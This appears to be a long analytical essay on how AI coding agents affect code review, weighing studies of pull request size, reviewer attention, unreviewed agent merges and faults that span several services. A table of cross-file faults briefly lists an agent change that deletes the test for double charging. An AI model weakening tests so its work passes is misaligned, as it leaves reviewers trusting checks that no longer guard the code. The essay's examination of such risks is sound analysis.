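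The evidence is better that merging code has become slower or harder. Salesforce's *Scaling code reviews* reports that AI reduced the time spent coding while pull requests took longer to complete. The O'Reilly article cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a service that runs automated builds and tests. Overall activity rose 59%, but activity on the main branch, where merged code goes, fell 7% for the median team.

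The cycle sustains itself only if larger pull requests also slow review. Google's reviewers took longer to send first comments on large changes, but *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), which predates today's agents, found no relationship between size and time to merge in 845,316 pull requests from popular GitHub projects. Batching doesn't change the total number of lines that need review, so it slows the queue only if large changes take longer to review per line or reviewers put them off.

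Even if this cycle occurs, pull requests need not keep growing forever. Suppose the fixed overhead of each pull request rises in proportion to the team's average pull request size, and output quadruples. Pull requests first double in size, which doubles the overhead. They then grow to 2.8 times their original size, then 3.4 times, and eventually level off at four times. At that size, the team produces as many pull requests per day as it did before output rose. It would produce fewer only if the overhead rose faster than size, or if something else also lengthened the queue.

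### Targets that reward smaller changes

Some employers encourage smaller pull requests, perhaps unintentionally, by counting how many each developer merges. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about needing to merge three a week. In the model, a reward for each merge offsets part of the fixed cost. If the reward is worth 15 minutes to a developer whose fixed cost is 20 minutes, the effective cost is 5 minutes, as in the last row of the table. The developer writes the same 400 lines a day but submits them as four pull requests instead of two.

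This may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, which had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Lines per developer rose by a factor of 2.4, which in the model should have made pull requests about 55% larger. Their average size grew by only 16%, while their number doubled. A target would explain the difference, but so would a drop in the effort needed for review.

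A rising number of pull requests is therefore poor evidence that AI helps a team deliver more. The O'Reilly article suggests instead tracking how long a feature takes to go from conception to delivery, or how often merged code reaches production without a rollback.

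## What happens to a reviewer as a change grows?

A reviewer of a large pull request has more lines to read and also more to keep in mind, because code in one file often depends on code in another. There is fairly good evidence that reviewers examine each part of a large change less closely, but only weak evidence for any particular size limit.

### Connections between files

Suppose the online shop changes the format of the messages its cart service sends to its discount service. One file writes the new message and another reads it. If the first labels the customer's entry "code" and the second looks for "discount_code", each file can still look correct by itself. To notice the mismatch, a reviewer has to remember the first file while reading the second.

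The number of pairs of files that might conflict in this way grows much faster than the number of files. A change to n files has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 files make 10 pairs and 40 files make 780. That is 78 times as many pairs from eight times as many files. Most pairs are unrelated, and perhaps none matters if the change only renames a function, but the reviewer has to work out which ones do.

Working memory, which holds information briefly during a task, limits how many of these connections a reviewer can keep in mind. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues that compared reviewers' working memory with their success at finding defects. Reviewers with more working memory were better at finding delocalized defects, which a reader can recognise only by considering code from several places together. Working memory was only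 weakly linked to finding other defects. This suggests that connections strain reviewers more than length does, although the experiment compared different people and didn't test how one person copes as a change grows.

Review tools can make the connections harder to see. GitHub and Gerrit, another review tool, list changed files alphabetically, so a dozen unrelated files may separate the shop's two. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 57.6% said it made them switch context more, interrupted their reasoning and added to their fatigue.

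Some of the relevant code isn't in the pull request. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent edited documentation, and the reviewer recommended a function defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag's automated method missed many such references, so the true share is probably higher.

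### How long 2,000 lines take to read

The most widely quoted reading speed comes from a 2006 study of code review at Cisco. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, AgileConnection's summary of the study, recommends reviewing no more than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a 2,000-line pull request would take four to five hours. The study also recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes because concentration fades, so the reviewer would need three to five sittings.

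The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, so one pull request of this size would take 40% to 83% of that time.

At the same speed of 500 lines an hour, reading every changed line at the company that He and colleagues studied would have taken about 10 hours a month per developer in early 2025 and 25 in April 2026. These are rough upper estimates, because some of the lines are in tests or generated files, which people can read quickly or skip.

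Splitting a 2,000-line change into ten parts doesn't reduce the hours needed to review it, and may add some, because the reviewer has to recall the context ten times. The case for smaller changes therefore depends on whether reviewers find more problems when they read the same code in smaller portions.

### The rule of 200 to 400 lines

The Cisco study is also the main source for the advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Over ten months, 50 developers of MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, reviewed every change before it went into the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. SmartBear, which made the review software, analysed the results and reported that defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines, dropped sharply in changes of more than 200 lines. It called 200 lines a good limit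 and 400 "the absolute maximum".

SmartBear makes a stronger claim when promoting a white paper, describing defect density as "almost zero after 400" lines. The company had an interest in the result, and the MeetingPlace team was a customer and had used the software since its alpha version, according to a SmartBear customer story.

The defect counts behind the rule come from far fewer than 2,500 reviews. According to Conley's blog post about the full study, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, SmartBear didn't fully trust the defects recorded in its database, so it counted defects from the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of the sample, which leaves about 117 reviews, all from one product, in which they found any.

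SmartBear also defined a defect broadly, as any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counts as well as a fix for a crash. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* and found that 75% didn't affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. A lower defect density in large changes could therefore mean that reviewers stopped commenting on style, which would matter less than missing bugs.

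Defect density is also hard to interpret because it depends on reading speed:

defects per thousand lines = 1,000 × (defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour)

Suppose a reviewer spends exactly one hour on every change and finds 15 defects, the hourly rate SmartBear says to expect. The reviewer then finds 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, 37.5 in a 400-line change and 7.5 in a 2,000-line change. The density falls by 90% because the reviewer spends less time on each line, even though they are equally alert throughout. More review time would fix this as well as a smaller change would.

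This may be roughly what happened at Cisco, since SmartBear concluded that reviewers found defects at the same hourly rate regardless of the change's size. But Conley also reports that SmartBear found no clear relationship between reading speed and size. If neither rate changed with size, defect density shouldn't have changed either, so at least one of these findings can be only approximately true. The hourly defect rate was only loosely constant, since 94% of reviews had fewer than 20 defects an hour but could still vary widely below that.

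SmartBear had no count of the defects that reviewers missed, so it had to guess what a low defect density meant. For large changes, it took this to mean that reviewers had overlooked problems. Reviewers also found hardly any defects in the roughly 15% of changes that authors had annotated before review, but SmartBear concluded that those authors had already fixed them. It read a sample of those reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the annotations, which supports its view. Conley was unconvinced and suspected that the annotations had made reviewers less critical.

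The study is reasonable evidence that one team found fewer problems per line in large changes, but it doesn't show that review stops working at 400 lines, or that the same limit suits both a database migration and a set of repetitive tests.

### Attention across a long list of files

According to Farrag, Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that the share of review comments at Microsoft that were useful fell as a change touched more files. This doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer useful comments, because reviewers may write more comments on a large change.

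An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives more direct evidence that attention fades. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, without telling them that it contained two bugs. One bug was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half the participants.

The first bug was in a discount function. Its documentation listed a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When the file containing the bug came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it. When the file came last, only 18 of 50 (36%) did. The researchers describe this as 64% lower odds (the number of people who found the bug divided by the number who missed it). The detection rate fell by about 41%.

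The second bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the shop charge British customers twice the correct shipping cost. Of the reviewers who saw its file first, 52% found it, compared with 43% of those who saw it last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The surrounding cases all had the statement, so its absence may have stood out wherever the file appeared. The discount bug, by contrast, was visible only to someone who compared the code with its documentation.

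Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The change was roughly 250 lines long, well within SmartBear's limits. The experiment didn't vary the size of the change, but if attention fades over five files, it probably fades further over 40.

Records from real projects show a similar pattern. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after they accounted for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) measured the effect of size directly in 330,343 pull requests with at least two files. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, going from 5 files to 15 cuts the odds by 60%. Some of that drop is harmless, since large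 pull requests often include renamed or generated files that need no comment.

It is less clear whether this lost attention lets more bugs through. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it also fixed a bug in it. The hidden-bug rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten and above 59% for those with more than 20. Very small changes therefore did no better than very large ones on this measure. The researchers suggest that tiny changes may give reviewers too little context.

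The measure is too crude to support a strong conclusion. It identifies fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in the developer's description, and the next fix to a file may be for a bug that is years old. It also classified 57% of the files it covered as buggy, an implausibly high share. Size explained very little of the variation, and the researchers warn against treating ten files as a target.

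### Size and time to merge

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, by Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, found only a weak link between the size of a pull request and how long it takes to merge. Across 100 projects, ten for each of ten programming languages, the correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that larger pull requests always take longer. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across the languages. The researchers also found no strong relationship in another 401,790 reviews from Gerrit and Phabricator.

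Other factors can outweigh size in determining how quickly a pull request is merged. Projects owned by companies such as Microsoft and Apple had larger pull requests than other projects (a median of 43 lines against 20) but merged them sooner (a median of 14 hours against 17).

Time to merge is a poor measure of review effort, because most of it is waiting. The median pull request in the study had 22 lines, which take about three minutes to read at 400 lines an hour, but it took 17 hours to merge. A pull request of 381 lines, larger than 90% of those in the study, would still take less than an hour to read. Careful reading could therefore take 17 times as long for the larger change and barely affect the time to merge. If reviewers hurried through large changes, that would also hide the effect of size, and Salesforce reports that review time for its largest pull requests levelled off or even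 fell.

Size is a better predictor of how much discussion a pull request needs. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.6 between size and the number of reviews and comments across 33,707 pull requests by agents.

They also tested whether size alone could identify the 20% of pull requests that needed the most discussion. Given one pull request from that group and one from outside it, a model using only size chose correctly 93% of the time on later pull requests from the same data, but only 65% of the time in repositories it hadn't seen before. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The size at which a pull request becomes demanding evidently varies between projects.

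These results are compatible with the experiments on attention. A large pull request can attract more comments in total while each file gets less scrutiny, and it can still merge almost as quickly as a small one.

### What reviewers report

The most recent account from reviewers is a November 2026 paper by Newman and colleagues. They first interviewed 24 developers at the same company, most of them chosen because they commented on the most pull requests in two big repositories. They then turned the themes of those interviews into survey questions and emailed them to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code. They received 2,590 usable responses, some of them incomplete.

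Oversized changes were the most frequent of the 21 challenges in the survey, and 47% of respondents encountered them at least half the time. Far more respondents said these changes had become more common since AI-assisted coding arrived than said they had become less common. The table shows some of the results.

| Reviewer's experience | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
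|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| A change merged before they could review it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

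In the last row, the difference between "more" and "less" was not statistically significant. Descriptions have improved, perhaps because AI tools write them, but more respondents still said they spent extra time working out what a change did. A description can list everything in a pull request without explaining why the author made the changes.

Reviewers also reported fatigue. Fifty-six percent said that review drained them more than it used to (24% disagreed), and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed). One interviewee recalled being asked to stay in full control of the code and suddenly losing the patience to read it line by line. Another said that many colleagues "just rubber stamp PRs".

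Size is only one possible cause, because respondents were also dealing with more pull requests. 56% said keeping up had become harder, against 22% who said it had become easier. The survey didn't test whether the people who saw the largest changes were also the most tired or the least thorough. It also didn't define "too large", so respondents might have disagreed about whether a 300-line change counted. If this company resembles the one He and colleagues studied, where few pull requests reached 500 lines, many of the changes reviewers found too large were much smaller than that.

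The response rate was only 9%, and people who are frustrated with review may have been more likely to answer. Only some respondents were asked about individual challenges, with 638 to 905 people answering each question about frequency and 242 to 317 answering each one about change since AI. The interviews may also overstate some problems. For example, interviewees complained that authors increasingly ignored their comments, but survey respondents more often said this had become less common.

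All these figures also rely on people's memories and judgement of their own reviewing, which can be wrong. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, 73% of participants said the position of the discount bug hadn't affected whether they found it.

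## How much scrutiny do AI-written changes get?

Code-hosting sites record when someone comments on a pull request, asks for changes or approves it, so researchers don't have to rely on reviewers' impressions of their own work. Of the two opposing accounts based on these records, the one with better evidence, at least for companies, is that reviewers read AI-written code, send more of it back and become the bottleneck. The other is that reviewers can't keep up with the code and approve it without reading it. The records are a poor guide to how closely anyone read the code.

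### Merges without review

Faros found that 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review when teams' AI use was high than when it was low, the most striking figure in support of the first account. Faros counts reviews by AI agents, so neither a person nor an AI agent had commented on these changes or approved them.

The report gives no starting rate, so a 31.3% increase could mean that the share of unreviewed merges rose from 1% to 1.3% or from 40% to 53%. It is also unclear whether Faros means the share of pull requests or their number. Developers merged 16.2% more pull requests in the high-use quarters, so if the 31.3% refers to the number per developer, the share rose by only about 13%. However, AI agents reviewed 25% of pull requests in this data, up from none in the company's previous report. The share merged without human review could therefore have risen faster than the share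 merged without any review.

Surveys suggest that some reviewers approve code they don't fully understand. In a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written code as well as code written by people. A company that sells code review tools sponsored the survey. The result fits the larger survey by Newman and colleagues, in which nearly half of reviewers reported becoming less thorough. But low confidence can also make people read more slowly or ask more questions, so neither result shows that reviewers approved code without checking it carefully.

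Some of Faros's own data supports the opposite account. When AI use was high, pull requests received 25% more comments, and the comments were 22.7% longer. The median time in review rose 441.5%, and the median wait for a first review rose 156.6%. Faros warns that larger pull requests would attract more comments anyway, and that it didn't separate people's comments from those of AI reviewers, which tend to be wordy. The times come from task-tracking software, where a task can be marked "in review" for days while no one looks at it. Still, a company can merge more code without review and also take longer to review the rest, and an average wouldn't show that both had happened.

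### Longer reviews and more requested changes

The best evidence that review has become a bottleneck comes from Chen and Stratton, the economists whose estimates of code output appeared earlier. They use records from Jellyfish that combine GitHub activity with data from calendars and Jira, a task-tracking program. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events and 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The November version extends the data to August 2026 and covers 445 million events and 720,542 engineers, according to Woodruff. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for proprietary information.

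Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare earlier adopters with firms that adopted late or not at all, much as He and colleagues compared developers. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences.

The method works only if the firms would have followed similar trends without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with the firms' growth. The estimate could still be biased if a firm tightened its review rules when it adopted agents.

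In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose 56.1% after firms adopted agents. The wait for a reviewer grew 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. These are separate estimates, so the total can rise by less than either part. Comments per pull request rose 38.6%.

The figures on requested changes come from the August version, as reported in Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated. Adopting agents raised the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes from 13% to 25%. In that version, review time rose 49% and comments per pull request rose 35%, while the size of pull requests did not change significantly.

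Much of the extra code didn't turn into finished work. The August version found no significant increase in the number of tasks firms completed, and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The November version estimates an increase of 13.7%, with borderline significance, so the earlier ceiling was probably too low. The new estimate is still far below the 44% increase in lines of code.

The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, and the estimated change was slightly negative. Woodruff concludes that agents submit worse code and that reviewers catch the additional problems before they reach customers. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without real review, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper. Jellyfish had also said of a preliminary version that code quality didn't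 seem to be suffering.

Bug reports are a weak test of that conclusion because they don't include outages and a fault can go unnoticed for months. Woodruff also acknowledges that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. But Faros, whose customers also pay for analytics, found 54% more bugs per developer when AI use was high, so the result may depend on the sample or on how each company records bugs.

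### Are reviewers reading harder?

Longer reviews don't necessarily involve more reading, although Woodruff describes the typical firm as "reading harder". One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed worked on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes. That colleague looked at the engineer's work about once a week, so a pull request could take six days longer than before without anyone spending more time reviewing it.

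The November version also estimates that review labor rose 43.4% after adoption, while coding labor fell 22.7%. If review labor reflects the total time people spent on review, reviewers would have spent about as long on each line as before, since lines of code rose 44%, and about 6% longer on each pull request. This is evidence against widespread rubber-stamping, but the 6% increase is much smaller than the 58.5% increase in the duration of reviews would suggest.

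The 35% increase in comments doesn't by itself show that people are commenting much more, because AI tools write some of the comments. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, and that these tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If a firm's pull requests used to receive 100 comments, all from people, and now receive 135, with 23.3% written by AI, then people now write about 104, an increase of only 4%. The increase in human comments could be larger, because firms may have had some AI comments before they adopted agents and the 23.3% may not apply equally to every firm.

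The 12-point rise in requested changes is harder to attribute to AI reviewers. They appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they would not quite account for the rise even if every one of those pull requests received a change request that no person would have made.

Josh King, chief technology officer of the AI company &above, told LeadDev that its projects had gone from three or four open pull requests at a time to more than 20, and that review was now about half of a developer's job. In a study by He and colleagues, the load on reviewers at one company roughly doubled. The number of people who already know a piece of code may limit how many more reviewers firms can assign. In Chen and Stratton's data, people familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews.

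### Bigger changes or worse drafts?

A larger pull request gives reviewers more to object to, so growth in size could explain why they request changes more often, even if the code is as good as before. To see how much growth that would take, suppose each line has the same small, independent chance of prompting a request for changes. The share of pull requests with at least one request is then:

share = 1 − e^(−rL)

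L is the number of lines in the pull request and r is the rate of objections per line. A share of 13% requires rL to be about 0.14, and a share of 25% requires about 0.29. If r stayed the same, pull requests would have had to roughly double in length.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in pull request size. Their estimates for lines and pull requests imply growth of about 6%, which would raise the share of pull requests that draw an objection from 13% to only 13.7%. Almost all of the increase must therefore come from more objections per line. This calculation assumes that objections are spread evenly across lines, which they aren't, but the remaining increase is so large that a more realistic formula would be unlikely to explain it.

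The number of pull requests doesn't explain the increase either. A longer queue delays each change, but it doesn't give reviewers new reasons to object to the code, and tired or hurried reviewers would probably object less. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents submit drafts that need more repair. If so, adding reviewers would shorten the queue but not reduce the number of changes they send back.

Chen and Stratton didn't measure the quality of drafts directly, and other explanations could fit their numbers. The engineer who described the once-a-week reviewer also said the company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Senior engineers may ask for more changes than other colleagues would, even when the code is no worse. Developers may also use agents to change unfamiliar parts of a system, where their own work would have needed more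 correction anyway.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar evidence from another dataset. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This increase is much smaller than the near doubling of requested changes, but the two measures aren't equivalent, because a pull request with five rounds of review counts only once in the share with requested changes.

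Draft quality is therefore the most likely explanation for the increase in Chen and Stratton's data, though stricter rules are a serious alternative. But at companies where pull requests have grown by half or more, such as those in Faros's data, the larger size may explain much of the extra work.

### Unreviewed pull requests in open source

Anyone can check whether an open-source pull request was reviewed, but the findings vary widely. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than 50% of merged agent pull requests on GitHub had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, which had stayed steady at 14%. They suggest that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and later began to treat it like any other contribution.

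The fall is the strongest evidence against the idea that people inevitably stop checking AI's work, but a smaller and later sample doesn't match it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Of these, 44.3% had not been reviewed by a person. The margin of error is about six percentage points, far too small to explain the gap from 14%.

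Differences between agents may explain part of the conflict. In Amplifying's sample, people reviewed 87.5% of pull requests from Cursor and 78.3% of those from GitHub Copilot, but only 38.7% from OpenAI Codex and 33.3% from Claude Code. A dataset with many Codex pull requests would therefore have a high no-review rate, and the overall rate could fall as other agents became more popular, even if no project changed its review habits.

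*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. Agents' pull requests received a review 71.08% of the time, slightly more often than people's did. But of the agent pull requests that were reviewed, 57.63% had only AI reviewers, 34.29% had both AI and human reviewers, and 8.08% had only human reviewers. Multiplying these rates shows that a person took part in recorded reviews of about 30% of all the agent pull requests.

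| Source | Agent pull requests examined | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, early 2026 | Close to 14% |
| Amplifying | Merged, May to June 2026 | 44% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | In repositories that also had human pull requests | About 70%, by calculation |

Measured scrutiny also depends on who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it could count as either the reviewer of the agent's work or its author. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine the change, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no comparable outside check.

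Their rounded figures show how much depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Out of 100 agent pull requests, 14 have no review, 40 have been reviewed only by that developer, and 46 have an outside reviewer. Out of 100 human pull requests, 14 have no review, 21 have been reviewed only by their author, and 65 have an outside reviewer. By this count, agents' work gets less independent review. But if the developer who invoked the agent counts as independent, the figure for agents rises to 86, higher than the figure for people. Agarwal and colleagues report this kind of reversal in their data.

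### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Even if projects review more agent pull requests than they used to, each reviewer could be paying less attention. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agents' work approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can occur together. For example, projects that adopt agents late may start with strict rules, which would lower the overall share of pull requests that get no review, while experienced reviewers elsewhere become more relaxed.

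Code reviews may be getting more permissive for reasons other than AI agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after the repositories began using agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends.

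Developers in the control repositories could still have used AI tools that left no trace in their pull requests, so Awan's result is better evidence about agents that openly submit code than about AI in general. The study also found no sign that developers became careless in their own work. Their pull request descriptions grew 76.8% longer after agents arrived, and their testing improved slightly.

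### Approvals and comments as measures of scrutiny

An approval doesn't show that someone read the change. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 364 merged agent pull requests from popular open-source projects, excluding any without human comments. In 79.1%, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits, and the rest were unclear.

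A merge without revisions may mean that nobody looked closely or that the change was fine. Agents' tasks are often small, and a developer can correct the agent before it opens the pull request. The 79.1% figure also depends heavily on Codex, which accounted for 167 of the 364 pull requests. Of those 167, 165 merged without visible revisions. Without Codex, the share falls to about 62%. Reviewers requested or made revisions in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests.

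A pull request can also have a human reviewer but receive little correction. Cursor had the highest rate of human review in Amplifying's sample, but 30 of Cursor's 33 merged pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' sample showed no feedback or reviewer edits. The samples differ in date and in the projects they cover, so the findings don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat the share of pull requests with a reviewer as a measure of careful reading.

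Missing records can also make a reviewed pull request look unreviewed, since a maintainer may read it closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without a comment. Speed is just as ambiguous. Amplifying found that the median time from opening to merge was 11 minutes for Codex's pull requests and 17 minutes for Devin's. That is enough time to read a short change properly but not a 2,000-line one. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) note in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* that quick reviews of agents' work could reflect confidence, superficial engagement or a lack of oversight.

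Comments come closer to showing that someone read the change, but most don't identify a defect. In Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft, done before AI wrote much code, only 14% did. People also use comments on agents' pull requests to give the agent instructions. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, such instructions made up 25.92% of human review comments on agent pull requests, compared with 1.63% on those written by people. A comment telling an agent to update its branch raises the comment count but doesn't show that anyone scrutinized the code.

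Requests for changes have a similar weakness. Peralta and colleagues found that before merging agents' work, reviewers commonly corrected missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or departures from a project's conventions, and less often the core behavior of the code. The common corrections are useful, but a reviewer can ask for them without working out whether the change does what it should.

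Companies have a strong incentive to make review faster, which makes these measures easier to misread. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output would rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. Recorded approval times would fall whether a firm made changes clearer and tests better or its reviewers read less of the code before approving it. Researchers could distinguish the two by planting known bugs in AI-written pull requests and counting how many of the bugs reviewers catch, as Fregnan and colleagues did with a five-file change.

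## What can go wrong when one merge touches many services?

Apiiro illustrates the danger of a large merge with an AI-written pull request that changed an authorization header in several services. This header shows the receiving program who is making a request or what they may do. The pull request missed one service that relied on the header, and authentication there failed silently. Apiiro says this could have exposed internal endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts requests from the company's other programs.

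### How the fault could have gone unnoticed

Apiiro tells the story in three sentences and doesn't name the company or explain how anyone found the fault. At the online shop, it might happen like this:

1. The shop's gateway, which receives all outside requests, adds a header called "user-role" to each one and passes it on. The refunds service reads the header and lets only staff issue refunds.
2. An agent renames the header "access-level" in the gateway and in every service it finds, and updates their tests.
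3. The agent misses the refunds service, which is in another repository.
4. After deployment, the refunds service looks for "user-role" and finds nothing.

What happens next depends on how the refunds service handles requests without the header. If it refuses them, refunds stop and staff complain within minutes. If it assumes they come from the shop's own programs and trusts them, any customer can issue a refund, and staff notice nothing because refunds still work for them.

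The refunds service's own tests would pass because they still use the old header. A reviewer wouldn't see the fault in the diff, which doesn't include the file that needed changing. The easiest check is to search every repository for the old name, but this can miss code that assembles the name from pieces. A more reliable check is a test that runs the real services together and tries to issue a refund as a customer. Testing only that staff can issue refunds would miss the fault. GitHub's guide similarly warns about missing permission checks in code that tests never run, and advises reviewers to trace one critical path from input to output.

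The fault in this case was that the agent missed the refunds service, and it would still have missed it if it had opened a separate pull request for each service it found. Apiiro nevertheless presents the case as a consequence of large pull requests, and Nussbaum told IT Brew that very large ones overload security review. A shorter diff might have left the reviewer more time to ask what was missing, but Apiiro gives no evidence of that.

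### Faults that spread across files

Missing a service is one of at least five kinds of fault that can spread across files or hide among them.

| Fault | Example at the online shop | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete propagation | The refunds service still expects the old header | A search for the old name, and a test of the services together |
| Mismatched interface | The cart sends prices in pounds and the discount service reads them as pence | A test of the sender's real messages against the receiver |
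| Copied secret or setting | The same cloud password appears in six configuration files | An automated scan for secrets |
| Weakened test | The diff deletes the test for double charging | A rule that flags every change to tests and automated checks |
| Inaccurate description | The description claims that every service has changed | A comparison with the list of changed files |

Agents often fail to make a change everywhere it is needed. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model on 120 real tasks, each of which required changes in two or three repositories. In 96 of the tasks, one repository supplied something that another used, much as one service does for another. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol, completed 42.5% of the tasks, and the others completed 10.8% to 37.5%.

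In 48 of the best agent's 69 failures, at least one repository passed all its tests of the new behavior while another didn't. One task called for the same feature in Sentry's error-monitoring libraries for Go, Python and Ruby, and the agent changed only the Go library. It overlooked or dismissed a necessary repository in 38% of its failures, and in 59% it changed every necessary repository but made a mistake in at least one. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

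*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports a milder form of the problem within a single repository, where agents often failed to keep all the related material, such as documentation, consistent with the code.

Wang and colleagues tested one possible remedy, giving each repository to a separate agent run, and got mixed results. On 89 tasks, separate runs raised the success rate for bug fixes from 34% to 45% but lowered it for new features from 43% to 32%. Separate runs edited many repositories that the single run had left untouched. But when an agent couldn't see the other repository's new code, it sometimes guessed wrong and wrote incompatible code.

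### Tests that miss a mismatch

Services can also share a mistake. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent made one Sentry program send the name of an error to a second program as plain text, although the task required structured information. The second program and the tests the agent added also expected plain text, so the tests passed.

Tests can also miss a mismatch if they replace the other service with a mock, a stand-in that gives fixed answers. A mock of the refunds service could accept the new header even though the real service ignored it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks keep tests fast and are often the right choice, but a team that relies on them also needs some tests that use the real services.

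Agents don't seem to break interfaces more often than people overall. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched Python code in the AIDev dataset for potential breaking changes, such as removing a function that other code might call. They found such changes in 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of people's. But agents had the higher rate in maintenance work. In refactoring, which reorganizes code without meaning to change what it does, the rate was 6.72% for agents and 4.36% for people, and in routine chores it was 9.35% and 4.95%. The researchers didn't establish whether any other code still used the old version, so many of these changes may have been harmless.

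### Secrets, weakened tests and inaccurate descriptions

Apiiro warns that an AI assistant editing many files can copy one access key into several services. An exposed key, like an exposed password, gives immediate access to whoever finds it. Deleting the key from the code leaves it in the repository's history, so the company would have to replace it everywhere. Apiiro found that developers using AI exposed two kinds of key for Microsoft's Azure cloud nearly twice as often as other developers did.

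Other evidence on whether AI-written code exposes more secrets varies by tool. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, found them in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found apparent passwords or keys in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Claude Code's rate was higher than people's, at 3.3%, but its median pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people's. A longer pull request has more places for a key to appear, so these figures don't show that Claude Code exposes more secrets per line.

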